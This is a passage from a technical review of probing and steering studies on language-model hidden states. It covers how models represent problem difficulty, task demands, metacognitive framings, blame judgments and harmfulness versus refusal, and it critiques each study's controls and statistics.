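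Probes on programming tasks have had weaker controls. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct's first attempt at each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks would pass the tests. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. After Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that length could predict linearly, the probe still reached 0.842, so length explains little of its success.

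However, the study did not compare the probe with a predictor that uses only the words of the task. On LiveCodeBench tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that predictors of this kind reached an AUROC of up to 0.86 when predicting another model's success, while their best activation probe reached 0.91.

### Transfer across languages and kinds of problem

Translation changes a problem's wording but keeps the problem the same. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 translate about 4,000 AMC problems from English into 20 other languages. They trained a ridge probe on each language and tested it on different problems in every language. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average Spearman correlation was 0.82 within a language and 0.78 across languages. Three other models gave similar results.

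Probes tested within a single language peaked at layer 30 of 32 on average, while transfer between languages peaked at about layer 16. Using the later layer for transfer lowered the correlation by 0.18, but using the earlier layer within a language lowered it by only 0.01. Civelli and colleagues conclude that the models first form a shared representation of difficulty and later make it specific to the language.

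Their results rule out a probe that relies only on English vocabulary, but the probe could be detecting the topic, since a problem about logarithms keeps its topic and many of its formulas when translated into Swahili. The parts of its difficulty also stay the same, so if a network stored steps and knowledge separately in a form shared by all languages, a probe for their sum would transfer just as well.

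Transfer between maths and programming would be more informative, since the sources of difficulty differ more. Lugoloobi and colleagues probed both domains but say they did not test transfer between them. They describe earlier work in which a direction for correct answers predicted success well on factual questions but less well on GSM8K, where its AUROC was about 0.6 to 0.7.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested transfer to programming by measuring behaviour instead of activations. It trained two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to judge whether they could solve maths or science problems, then had them make the same judgement about 722 Python problems without further training. Macro-F1, which averages the quality of the judgements over solvable and unsolvable problems, rose from 0.36 to 0.64 in the smaller model and from 0.41 to 0.63 in the larger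 one. The trained models also claimed they could solve fewer of the harder problems.

This is good evidence that something they learned applies to both domains. Some of the gain may come from learning to report failure at all, since a model that always reports success has a macro-F1 below 0.5. The rest could come from one shared variable for difficulty or from several cues that matter in both domains.

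*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied a related question and found only partial transfer between tasks. It trained probes to distinguish between states in which a model's reasoning recovers and states in which it fails, then tested each probe on other tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the three arithmetic tasks transferred worst to the non-arithmetic tasks, but better to the other arithmetic tasks. A structure with both general and specific components would produce this pattern, although these probes do not predict difficulty scores.

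### Three steering experiments that disagree

Three studies have steered models along directions for difficulty, and their results appear to conflict.

| | Sheng and colleagues, June 2025 | Lugoloobi and Russell, October 2025 | Gjølbye and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Five reasoning models, 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Problems | Maths | Maths | Programming |
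| Direction | Average for hard problems minus average for easy ones | Probe weights | Probe weights, after removing reasoning length |
| Comparison | No steering | No steering | Random and orthogonal directions |
| Effect of steering towards "hard" | Longer reasoning, slightly higher accuracy | Longer answers, mostly lower accuracy | No consistent effect on reasoning length |

In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average activations for the easiest level of the MATH dataset from those for each of the other four levels. The four difference vectors had cosines of about 0.99 with each other, and they grew longer as the level rose. Subtracting a shared average raises the cosines, but usually not this much. The level averages therefore lie almost on a straight line.

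A network that represents steps and knowledge separately could also produce such a line. If harder levels need more steps and more knowledge in a fixed proportion, the level averages move along the directions for steps and knowledge in that same proportion. The cosines would then be close to 1 even if the network had no variable for the total.

Adding the average of the four directions made the models reason for longer, and subtracting it shortened their reasoning. The final answers stayed the same length. Moderate steering towards "hard" also raised average accuracy on three maths benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

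Lugoloobi and Russell found the opposite effect on accuracy. Steering Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy" made its answers shorter and more accurate and led it to write more Python code. Steering towards "hard" made its answers longer and reduced accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that the weakest setting improved accuracy on hard ones.

The two studies agree that steering in the "hard" direction makes output longer. Extra length can help a reasoning model that uses it to check its work. In Lugoloobi and Russell's example, it was no help, because the unsteered Qwen model repeated one word until it reached the output limit. They reported no random or orthogonal control directions. Any steering that broke such loops might have improved accuracy, and steering one way or the other along a random direction could have done this. The experiment therefore does not show that the improvement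 depends on difficulty.

Gjølbye and colleagues included those controls, steering R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at nine strengths along the probe's direction, a random direction and an orthogonal one. With all three, average reasoning length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens and showed no trend with strength. These averages exceed the study's stated generation limit of 32,768 tokens, so the steering runs must have used another limit or unit. It is unclear how much longer the reasoning could have become before reaching the limit.

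The main outcome was directness, the straight-line distance between the first and last activations of the reasoning divided by the length of the path between them. After correction for reasoning length, harder programming problems had more direct paths. With steering along the probe's direction, the correlation between difficulty and corrected directness stayed between 0.36 and 0.53. It was between 0.26 and 0.43 for random directions and between 0.32 and 0.49 for orthogonal ones. Both ranges overlap with the range for the probe's direction, and none of the three showed a steady trend.

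Their result contradicts that of Sheng and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Before fitting the probe, Gjølbye and colleagues removed whatever reasoning length could predict from both the activations and the difficulty scores. If some direction in the activations represents the planned length of reasoning, this step would have removed much of that direction from the probe. They also steered with ridge weights, which are usually worse than differences of means for changing behaviour. They did not measure accuracy in the steering test, so they did not repeat Lugoloobi and Russell's experiment.

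Gjølbye and colleagues also tried erasure, removing directions until the probe's R² fell from 0.215 to 0.012 for programming and from 0.295 to 0.017 for maths. The correlation between difficulty and directness hardly changed. But in the single-direction version of this test, they recalculated directness from recorded activations without running the model on the altered ones. Removing one of 3,584 dimensions barely changes distances, so this result is weak evidence about whether the model uses difficulty information.

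Lee, Yin and colleagues altered attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They weakened heads that seemed to respond to hard problems and strengthened those that responded to easy ones, then used a separately trained probe to predict difficulty. Predicted difficulty fell by 0.65 in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and by 0.27 in Llama, far more than when they altered random heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell by 0.14, less than the 0.37 drop from altering random heads.

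The opposite intervention, towards "hard", had inconsistent effects on output length. Compared with altering other heads of similar activation strength, it lengthened Llama's output by 289 tokens and Qwen's by 36 but shortened R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's by 101. These heads affect output length, but the results do not support the idea that the models share a variable that makes them write more when a problem seems harder.

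### Which structures remain possible

A single common cause does not explain everything researchers call difficulty. The success probe predicts the network's failures better than human difficulty scores do, and its predictions diverge from those scores as effort rises. We would not expect this combination if one variable in the network were behind both human difficulty and the network's own chance of success.

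For human difficulty alone, these studies do not settle which structure is right, because none had separate ratings for steps, knowledge and ambiguity. Without those ratings, they could not compare the part probes, erase the total and look for the parts, or steer along what remains of one part. A structure with separate parts needs the fewest assumptions to explain why the score is readable, why it transfers between languages and why so much of it disappears after a control for topic. A general-plus-specific structure would explain the same results, and the transfer of self-assessment from maths to programming gives it some support.

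The network might also compute a sum, and the direction that Sheng and colleagues found is the best candidate for representing it. Researchers could test this by varying one part of a problem's difficulty at a time and checking whether reasoning length follows the total. This test needs a rating for each part, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) supplies such ratings for 18 task demands.

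## Task demands and self-monitoring probed one dimension at a time

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover knowledge of fields such as the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a fully competent person would need to read and complete it.

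Each demand is rated on a scale from 0, for a question that doesn't make that demand, to "5 or more". A rubric describes each level and gives three example questions for it. A puzzle about where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it without her knowing might get a 4 for reasoning about other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Ten simple additions that must all be right are harder than one, but the extra difficulty comes from their volume, and the quantitative demand stays the same. A single difficulty score could not distinguish them from one harder calculation.

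GPT-4o rated the questions. Five people also rated a sample of them and agreed on joint ratings, which correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale. Most pairs of scales had low or moderate correlations across the questions. Only two correlations exceeded 0.8, and both involved the scale for forming concepts and abstractions.

The study then used a random forest to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a question correctly, based on the 18 ratings and the chance of guessing wrong. The average AUROC was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A Llama model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the question's text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but only 0.79 on new ones.

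The comparison used each model's average accuracy as its single number, which has an AUROC of 0.5 because it assigns every question the same chance of success. The result therefore does not show that 18 ratings predict success better than one difficulty score per question would. Six of the inputs predicted success about as well as the full set.

A profile of demands may predict success better than their total. In one of the study's examples, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and is given a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It should fail because the second demand exceeds the corresponding ability. A question with demands of 0, 1, 3 and 1 has the same total, 5, but each demand is below the corresponding ability. If success depends on the largest shortfall, a network that predicts its own success would have to use the separate demands instead of their sum.

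The list of scales is still the researchers' choice. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rating method to a different set of 18 capabilities, including several kinds of memory and executive control. Even if a probe could read all 18 demands from a network's activations, the network might not divide tasks up that way.

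### Three requirements read before the answer

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed language models for three properties of a user's request: whether it needs outside information, whether that information needs processing (such as a comparison or a calculation), and whether fulfilling the request would change something in the world. A question about a footballer's current club has only the first property, while a request to book the cheapest flight has all three. These yes-or-no properties define eight kinds of request.

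The researchers trained logistic probes on 1,600 requests, using activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On 920 new requests, the three probes for Llama 3.1 8B had accuracies of 97.3%, 97.3% and 99.2%, and were all correct on the same request 94.0% of the time. Three other models reached 92.5% to 94.8% on this joint measure. Classifiers that used only the text of the request reached 83% to 86%.

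Some of the probes' success depends on wording. On 220 requests with misleading cues, joint accuracy for Llama fell to 60%, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. One of these requests mentioned a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that something must be looked up, but the request already included the requested number.

The joint accuracy is good evidence that the three probes do not all read the same variable. If they did, each probe would split that variable's range at one threshold. Three thresholds create at most four intervals, so the probes could correctly identify at most four of the eight kinds of request. Because the test set contains equal numbers of each kind, joint accuracy could not exceed 50%. This argument would be weaker if the three properties usually occurred together, as the parts of difficulty often do.

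It is less clear whether the models use this information. Choo and colleagues asked Llama to classify the requests itself, with four examples in the prompt, and it got all three properties right for only 68% of them. They did not test whether changing the probed information would affect which tools a model chose.

The cosines between Llama's three probes were 0.016, −0.009 and −0.030. Choo and colleagues caution that values near zero do not establish that the properties are independent in meaning. We would also expect cosines this small between unrelated directions chosen at random. If we rotate the space so that one of two random unit vectors lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. With Llama's 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64,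 or about 0.016. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031, as do all three pairs of probes.

The probes also come from different layers (14, 7 and 16). A network can represent the same variable along different directions in different layers, so even two probes for the same property might have a cosine similarity near zero if they came from layers 7 and 16.

### Six dimensions or one

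A study of how models represent their own situation shows how much the choice of measure matters. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, examined six dimensions of what they call functional metacognition:

- whether the model is being evaluated
- how capable it is
- how much is at stake
- how much effort to spend
- how expert the audience is
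- whether to answer strictly or explore

For each dimension, the researchers wrote 200 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair contained the same question with opposite framings. In one, for instance, the answer would be scored for correctness, while in the other a friend was asking casually. They trained a logistic probe to tell the two framings apart. They also subtracted the average activations for one framing from those for the other. This gave six difference vectors per model, on which they ran a principal component analysis.

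| Model | Average probe accuracy | Largest cosine between probes | First component's share of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.63 | 0.07 | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 96.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.00 | 0.04 (three probes only) | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 0.15 | 96.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.74 | 0.16 | 68.0% |

The cosines averaged about 0.06 or less in magnitude in every model, which suggests six independent dimensions, but the first component's large share suggests mainly one. Li and colleagues conclude that the differences mostly reflect a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, and that the probes isolate a specific direction for each dimension within it. They say this confirms that the six dimensions are structurally independent.

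The suggestion that the shared signal represents "modified" is probably wrong. Both prompts in each pair contain a framing, so such a signal should largely cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. A standard principal component analysis also begins by subtracting the mean of the vectors, which would remove any signal that was equally strong in all six. A large first component doesn't require a shared signal. If the six differences were perpendicular but one was five times as long as the others, the first component would still account for more than 80% of the variance. The cosines between the difference vectors would help test for a shared signal, because they do not depend on length.

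The low cosines are not conclusive either. In Llama-4-Scout, the probe for audience expertise had an accuracy of 0.43, worse than guessing, and its cosine with each of the other five probes was 0.00. A probe that has learned nothing useful can therefore look independent of the others. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the evaluation and strictness probes was 0.25. That is small in absolute terms but about 16 times the typical value for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which suggests that the two probes have something in common.

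There is also some doubt about what the probes measure. Li and colleagues tested them on factual questions from a different dataset, and the average accuracy for Qwen3-14B was 0.94. But they reused the same framing templates, so a probe that detected phrases like "answer immediately" would transfer just as well as one that detected a model's planned effort. In Qwen3-30B, the effort probe was already perfect after the first layer, as we would expect if the wording were enough.

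### The direction a probe reads and the direction a variable moves

The weights of a probe need not point in the direction in which the activations change when the variable changes. Stefan Haufe and colleagues explained this problem in 2014 for linear models of brain recordings. Suppose a network has two activations,

h = (y + n, n)

where y is the variable of interest and n is unrelated noise. The best probe for y has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first removes the noise. But when y increases by 1, only the first activation changes, so the encoding direction of y is (1, 0). The second activation contains no information about y on its own. The probe uses it only to cancel noise.

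Noise of this kind can make separate variables look related. If two independent variables appear as

h = (y₁ + n, y₂ + n, n)

then their encoding directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are perpendicular. Their probes are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.5 only because both subtract the same noise.

The opposite error is more relevant to the metacognition study. If two framings both raise a shared activation by 10, and each also raises an activation of its own by 1, the differences between the averages are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0.99. If the three activations vary independently across questions, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance of that activation. This gives weights of (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1), and the cosine between the probes is only 0.01.

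The two probes still have a lot in common. The shared activation contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the gap between each probe's average outputs for the two framings, as much as the framing's own activation does. Within a framing, the two probes' outputs correlate at 0.5, and a cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations would also be 0.5. The ordinary cosine is close to zero because the shared activation takes large values and so needs only a small weight.

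So one dataset can produce both patterns Li and colleagues found. Differences of means measure how the average activations shift, while probe weights are chosen to best separate the framings given all the other variation. The structure in this example has both general and specific parts, and someone who looked only at the cosines between probes would miss the general part.

Researchers can convert a linear probe into an encoding direction by multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. In Haufe's example, if y and n both have a variance of 1, this turns the probe weights (1, −1) into the encoding direction (1, 0). When the best probe for two classes comes from a difference of means as just described, multiplying its weights by the within-class covariance recovers that difference.

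A more direct check for the six dimensions would be to apply the evaluation probe to prompts that differ only in their stakes. If its output changes, the probe is detecting something that evaluation and stakes share, regardless of the cosine between them. Each dimension would need several differently worded framings, because otherwise the probe could be responding to particular phrases.

### Does steering separate the dimensions?

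Steering could provide evidence of independence that cosines cannot. Li and colleagues steered the models along each probe's direction and scored the answers for signs of the intended change, such as brevity or cautious phrases. On a set of only 16 maths problems, Qwen3-14B got seven right when steered towards higher self-assessed capability, four when steered towards lower, and six when unsteered. In the two larger Qwen models, steering towards higher self-assessed capability lowered the score for confident behaviour.

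They also added all six directions at once. They argue that if the dimensions are independent, all six should then move as predicted. They report that one, three, five and four of the six did so in the Qwen models, from smallest to largest, and three did in Llama-4-Scout. That is 16 out of 30, when chance alone would give about 15. The apparent improvement with size may be real, but tests on 16 questions per model are too small to establish it.

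Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, ran a better-controlled test on judgments of responsibility and blame. In psychological theories, these judgments depend on whether a person acted intentionally and voluntarily, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. Two people can be alike in one of these respects and differ in another. In one story from the study, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, without knowing that workers are cleaning one of them. A platoon leader who does know chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the order. The soldier has as much foreknowledge as the platoon leader but acts less freely.

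The researchers trained a probe for each of the five dimensions in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used the activations from just before the model gave its judgment of "no", "low", "medium" or "high". For the stories based on classic psychological scenarios, they tested each probe on a type of scenario absent from its training data. The probes were most accurate for intention and obligation, with balanced accuracy approaching 90% in the larger models.

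Before steering, Yu and colleagues subtracted the part of each probe's weight vector that a weighted sum of the other four probes' vectors could reproduce. Adding the remaining vector to the activations changes the target probe's output but leaves the outputs of the other four almost unchanged. This applies the remainder test to a judgment that several dimensions are supposed to influence.

Theory predicts that strengthening any of the five dimensions increases responsibility and blame, and that weakening it reduces them. A dimension passed if significantly more than half of the judgments moved as predicted when compared with each of no steering, steering along a random direction, and steering along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. If the model's original answer was "low" or "medium", the judgment had to rise with steering in one direction and fall with steering in the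 opposite direction.

| Dimension | Where steering moved judgments as predicted |
|---|---|
| Intention | All five models, for both responsibility and blame, at 60% and 80% of the models' depth |
| Obligation | The same |
| Voluntariness | All five models, but only at some intermediate layers |
| Foreknowledge | Both judgments in the Llama models, only responsibility in the Qwen models |
| Controllability | A few isolated layers |

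At 60% depth, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, dimension and judgment passed, compared with six at 20% depth and nine at the final layer. A dimension that fails may still have an influence, because an effect on fewer than half of the judgments would also count as a failure.

One of the theories offers a possible reason for the weak controllability result. In that theory, a person's ability to prevent harm matters mainly when the harm was unintentional, so a test that pools all the stories could miss its effect. But obligation also matters mainly when the harm was unintentional in that theory, and it passed in every model.

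For intention and obligation, these results are much stronger evidence of separate, usable variables than low cosines would be. They rule out that any push of the same size would have worked, and they make it unlikely that one dimension's effect came entirely from another. The main remaining problem is that the researchers fitted the probes to activations from just before the model answered. Those activations may already represent the coming judgment, and because people who have a duty to prevent harm usually get more of the blame, a probe could use that judgment to predict obligation. Steering along the probe's direction could then push the model towards answering "high" without changing anything it represents about duty.

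Some of this information was available before the model began to reason. Probes on the last token of the prompt averaged 73.8% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for those at the judgment. To separate a dimension from the judgment, a study could also remove the direction of a probe for the judgment before steering.

The test for a computed sum would also be informative here. If later layers use only an overall level of blame, strengthening intention and weakening obligation by an offsetting amount should not change the model's judgment or anything else that depends on blame, such as the punishment it recommends.

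## Harmfulness: shared and category-specific directions

A harmfulness label groups acts that may have little in common, such as writing ransomware and giving bad advice about a pension, whereas the five dimensions of blame all describe the same act. Two studies of how language models represent harmfulness use the taxonomy of CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) took CatQA's 11 categories from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. They divided each category into five subcategories and wrote ten questions for each subcategory with the help of a language model.

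| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
| Illegal activity | theft, cybercrime, drugs, trafficking in people, weapons |
| Child abuse | neglect, physical and emotional abuse, online predators, sexual exploitation |
| Hate, harassment and violence | terrorism, online bullying, violence based on gender, hatred of racial or religious groups |
| Malware and viruses | ransomware, spyware, adware, trojans, other malicious programs |
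| Physical harm | making weapons, assault, self-harm, mishandling dangerous materials, other unsafe practices |
| Economic harm | job and investment scams, manipulating markets, financial fraud, stealing intellectual property |
| Fraud and deception | phishing, counterfeits, stolen identities, misleading adverts, other scams |
| Adult content | nude images, pornography, adult jokes, erotic writing, explicit dialogue |
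| Political campaigning | lobbying, activism, election adverts, partisan commentary, political misinformation |
| Privacy violation | deepfakes, surveillance, stolen data, tracking someone's location, publishing personal details (doxxing) |
| Tailored financial advice | advice on tax, debt, pensions, property and personal investments |

Harmfulness is a formative score here, because the companies' policies define it. If the companies stopped prohibiting tailored financial advice, the label would cover fewer requests, but the requests themselves would not change. The categories also overlap. Weapons come under both illegal activity and physical harm, and a question about breaking into a computer could belong to illegal activity, malware or privacy violation.

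### Fifty-five probes with one main direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a logistic probe for each of the 55 subcategories at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish the tokens of ten harmful questions from those of ten harmless prompts. All the probes used the same harmless prompts, from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions for language models. The probes took the output of the attention heads as input and had an average accuracy of 0.90 on held-out data.

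The researchers then stacked the 55 weight vectors at each layer and calculated their effective rank, the smallest number of directions that account for a chosen share of the vectors' total squared length. With the share set at 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Shah and colleagues concluded that harmfulness occupies a subspace of very low rank, and they treated its main direction as a representation of harmfulness. One direction also dominated in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, but it accounted for a smaller share of the total squared length.

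The probes transferred poorly to new data. Shah and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, and 100 school maths problems, and counted a prompt as harmful if any of the 55 probes flagged it. Accuracy averaged 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The probes did not flag most of the maths problems, but in the early and late layers they also missed many of the harmful requests.

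Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the originals. In Qwen, the average was 0.89 for both the original and new probes. The researchers interpret this as a sign that each subcategory has structure beyond one direction.

That conclusion needs a stricter test. As Haufe's example showed, a probe's weights may not point along the difference between the two classes' average activations. If the cosine between these two directions is 0.3, removing the weight direction leaves 95% of the difference between the averages, and a new probe can use it. LEACE, which removes everything that covaries with the label, would have tested more fairly whether a second dimension exists.

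### What a shared baseline can produce

The low rank may come from the ten harmless prompts and not from harmfulness. Suppose the probe for subcategory k has the weights

w_k = βs + u_k

where s is a direction of length 1 that separates the Alpaca prompts from CatQA questions of every kind, and u_k is a direction of length 1 for that subcategory alone. Suppose also that all these directions are perpendicular. The 55 weight vectors then have a total squared length of 55(β² + 1), of which 55β² lies along s. A direction tilted slightly from s towards the average of the u_k captures a little more, 55β² + 1, so the main direction's share is

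(55β² + 1) / (55(β² + 1))

| β | Cosine between two probes | Share of the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 4.3 | 0.95 | 95% |

At β = 4.3, the effective rank is 1 at the 95% threshold, although every subcategory still has its own direction. The other 54 directions share the remaining 5% of the energy. The calculation doesn't require s to represent harm, so s could instead represent the style of the questions.

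If the probes were simple differences of means, a β of 4.3 would put the harmless prompts about three times as far from each subcategory as the subcategories are from one another. This is plausible for these prompts. The 55 sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print, one per subcategory, all begin with "How can I", and *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alpaca's prompts cover a broader range of topics and styles than CatQA's.

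Other results from Shah and colleagues also suggest that the probes mostly share something other than harm. They applied the probes to 300 prompts from another dataset and listed the words with the highest scores. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

Shah and colleagues also sorted the weight vectors into clusters and compared these with CatQA's 11 categories. The average match was 0.0003, on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. We would expect the probes for ransomware and spyware to be more alike than those for ransomware and neglect. Overlaps in the taxonomy may explain part of the mismatch, but the subcategory-specific part of each probe may also be largely noise. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), a study of harmfulness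 probes in several languages, describes even 450 examples as far too few to determine a probe's 3,584 or 4,096 weights. Shah and colleagues had only 20 prompts per probe. Each prompt supplied many tokens, but tokens from the same prompt are not independent examples.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of style directly. They trained classifiers on last-layer activations to distinguish several collections of harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless ones. One classifier, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from the collections it had trained on, but recognised only 29% of HarmBench's requests as harmful. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence's form, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread". A classifier trained on AdvBench, another harmful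 collection, still labelled 79% of AdvBench's rewritten prompts as harmful. The share fell to 4% when GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different form.

Evidence also suggests that Shah and colleagues' main direction is related to harm. In the middle layers, their probes recognised many HarmBench requests, so they detected something common to two separate harmful collections. On 100 harmful requests, steering Llama away from the main direction raised the share of safe answers from 89% to as much as 100%, with only a small loss of general knowledge. A direction that represented only style would probably not have this effect.

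The steering result is hard to interpret because the study did not compare it with steering along random directions. A generic baseline can also make a steering vector stronger. Ghosh and colleagues built vectors for Llama-2-7B from CatQA questions, using as the baseline either harmless questions matched to each category or Alpaca prompts. On questions about physical harm, steering with the matched version reduced unsafe answers from 80% to 55%, while the Alpaca version reduced them to zero. For hate and violence, the corresponding rates after steering were 65% and zero. Pushing a model towards ordinary Alpaca-style instructions may make its answers safe whether or not the vector isolates harmfulness. Erasing the main direction in Shah and colleagues' study only raised the share of safe answers from 89% to 91%, so there is little sign that Llama's recognition of harmful requests depended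 on it.

A simple control would be to train 55 more probes on harmless "How can I" questions, on topics such as gardening and knitting, against the same ten Alpaca prompts. If one direction again accounted for 95% of the energy, the low rank would not be evidence about harmfulness.

### Matched pairs and category residuals

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, avoided the shared baseline by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and form. In one pair, the harmful prompt is about secretly copying a coworker's private files and the harmless one is about backing up one's own. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories and another 100 that mixed all the categories. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

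For each category c, they subtracted the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones, which gave a category vector v_c. The mixed pairs gave a general vector v_g in the same way. They then removed from each category vector whatever lay along the general one:

residual_c = v_c − (v_c · v_g / ‖v_g‖²) v_g

Park and colleagues added each residual to the activations for 100 harmless Alpaca prompts and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. This is the remainder test applied to harmfulness. If the models had only one variable for harm, adding a residual should not make a harmless request seem harmful.

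The residuals for hate and for adult content had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice, had little or no effect.

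The order of the categories was very similar across models, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. The result also held on another 100 harmless prompts.

This is good evidence for a general-plus-specific structure, at least for hate and adult content. It resembles a bifactor model, which has one general factor and a factor for each group, but here the specific parts are directions inside the network and change its behaviour. Park and colleagues compared these results only with those of the unsteered network. But they gave all the residuals the same length, and steering by that length along the malware residual did very little, so the amount of steering alone can't explain the hate residual's effect.

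The residuals may still contain a category's topic as well as its harmfulness. One of the adult-content pairs contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, which also differ in sexual content. A model that answers "yes, this could cause harm" after a push along this residual may be responding to the sexual topic. Topic could also explain the agreement between models. If the pairs for one category differ more in topic than those for another, every model's vectors will reflect that difference. A control with directions for harmless topics would help separate topic from harm.

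The null results for malware and fraud are weaker evidence because scaling every residual to the same length magnifies the noise in short ones, as in Kuli's experiments on emotional speech. Because of this scaling, the effects also do not measure how much of a category's harmfulness lies outside the general direction. Cosines between the category vectors and the general vector would have indicated this, but Park and colleagues do not report them.

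A related result on moral concepts suggests that the shared part can be modest. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reports earlier work on directions for moral foundations, which are broad moral concerns, such as care and fairness, in one psychological theory. The directions had average cosines of 0.23 to 0.27, and their first component accounted for 38% of the variance, compared with 18% for random directions. Six directions of equal length with cosines of 0.25 would give 37.5%. The moral directions therefore have a common component, but it accounts for far less than the 95% in Shah and colleagues' study.

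*HarmThoughts* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, and the pattern held across four models. But those directions concern what a model does, so they may not match how it represents what a user asks for.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so a vector built from these pairs could represent refusal instead of harm. To reduce this risk, they read the activations at the last token of the user's request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) had found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that harmfulness and refusal are easiest to tell apart by their position in the prompt.

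Activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, even for harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds, clustered by whether the model refused.

Clusters alone can't rule out that the model handled some requests wrongly because it misjudged their harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which harmfulness and refusal predict opposite answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. If the model recognises harm, it should answer "Certainly", whereas a push towards refusing should favour "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal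 direction generally left it at "No". In ordinary use, however, steering along either direction could make the model refuse a harmless request.

According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do. A network might therefore represent different kinds of harm differently but refuse them in much the same way.

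Park and colleagues used the same question in their steering experiments, and also measured how often each residual made the model refuse a harmless request. Within each model, the effects on harm judgments and refusals ranked the categories similarly, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, but could differ greatly in size. Qwen's hate residual raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1.0% of requests, while its illegal-activity residual raised judgments of harm by 5.1 points and made it refuse 7.1%.

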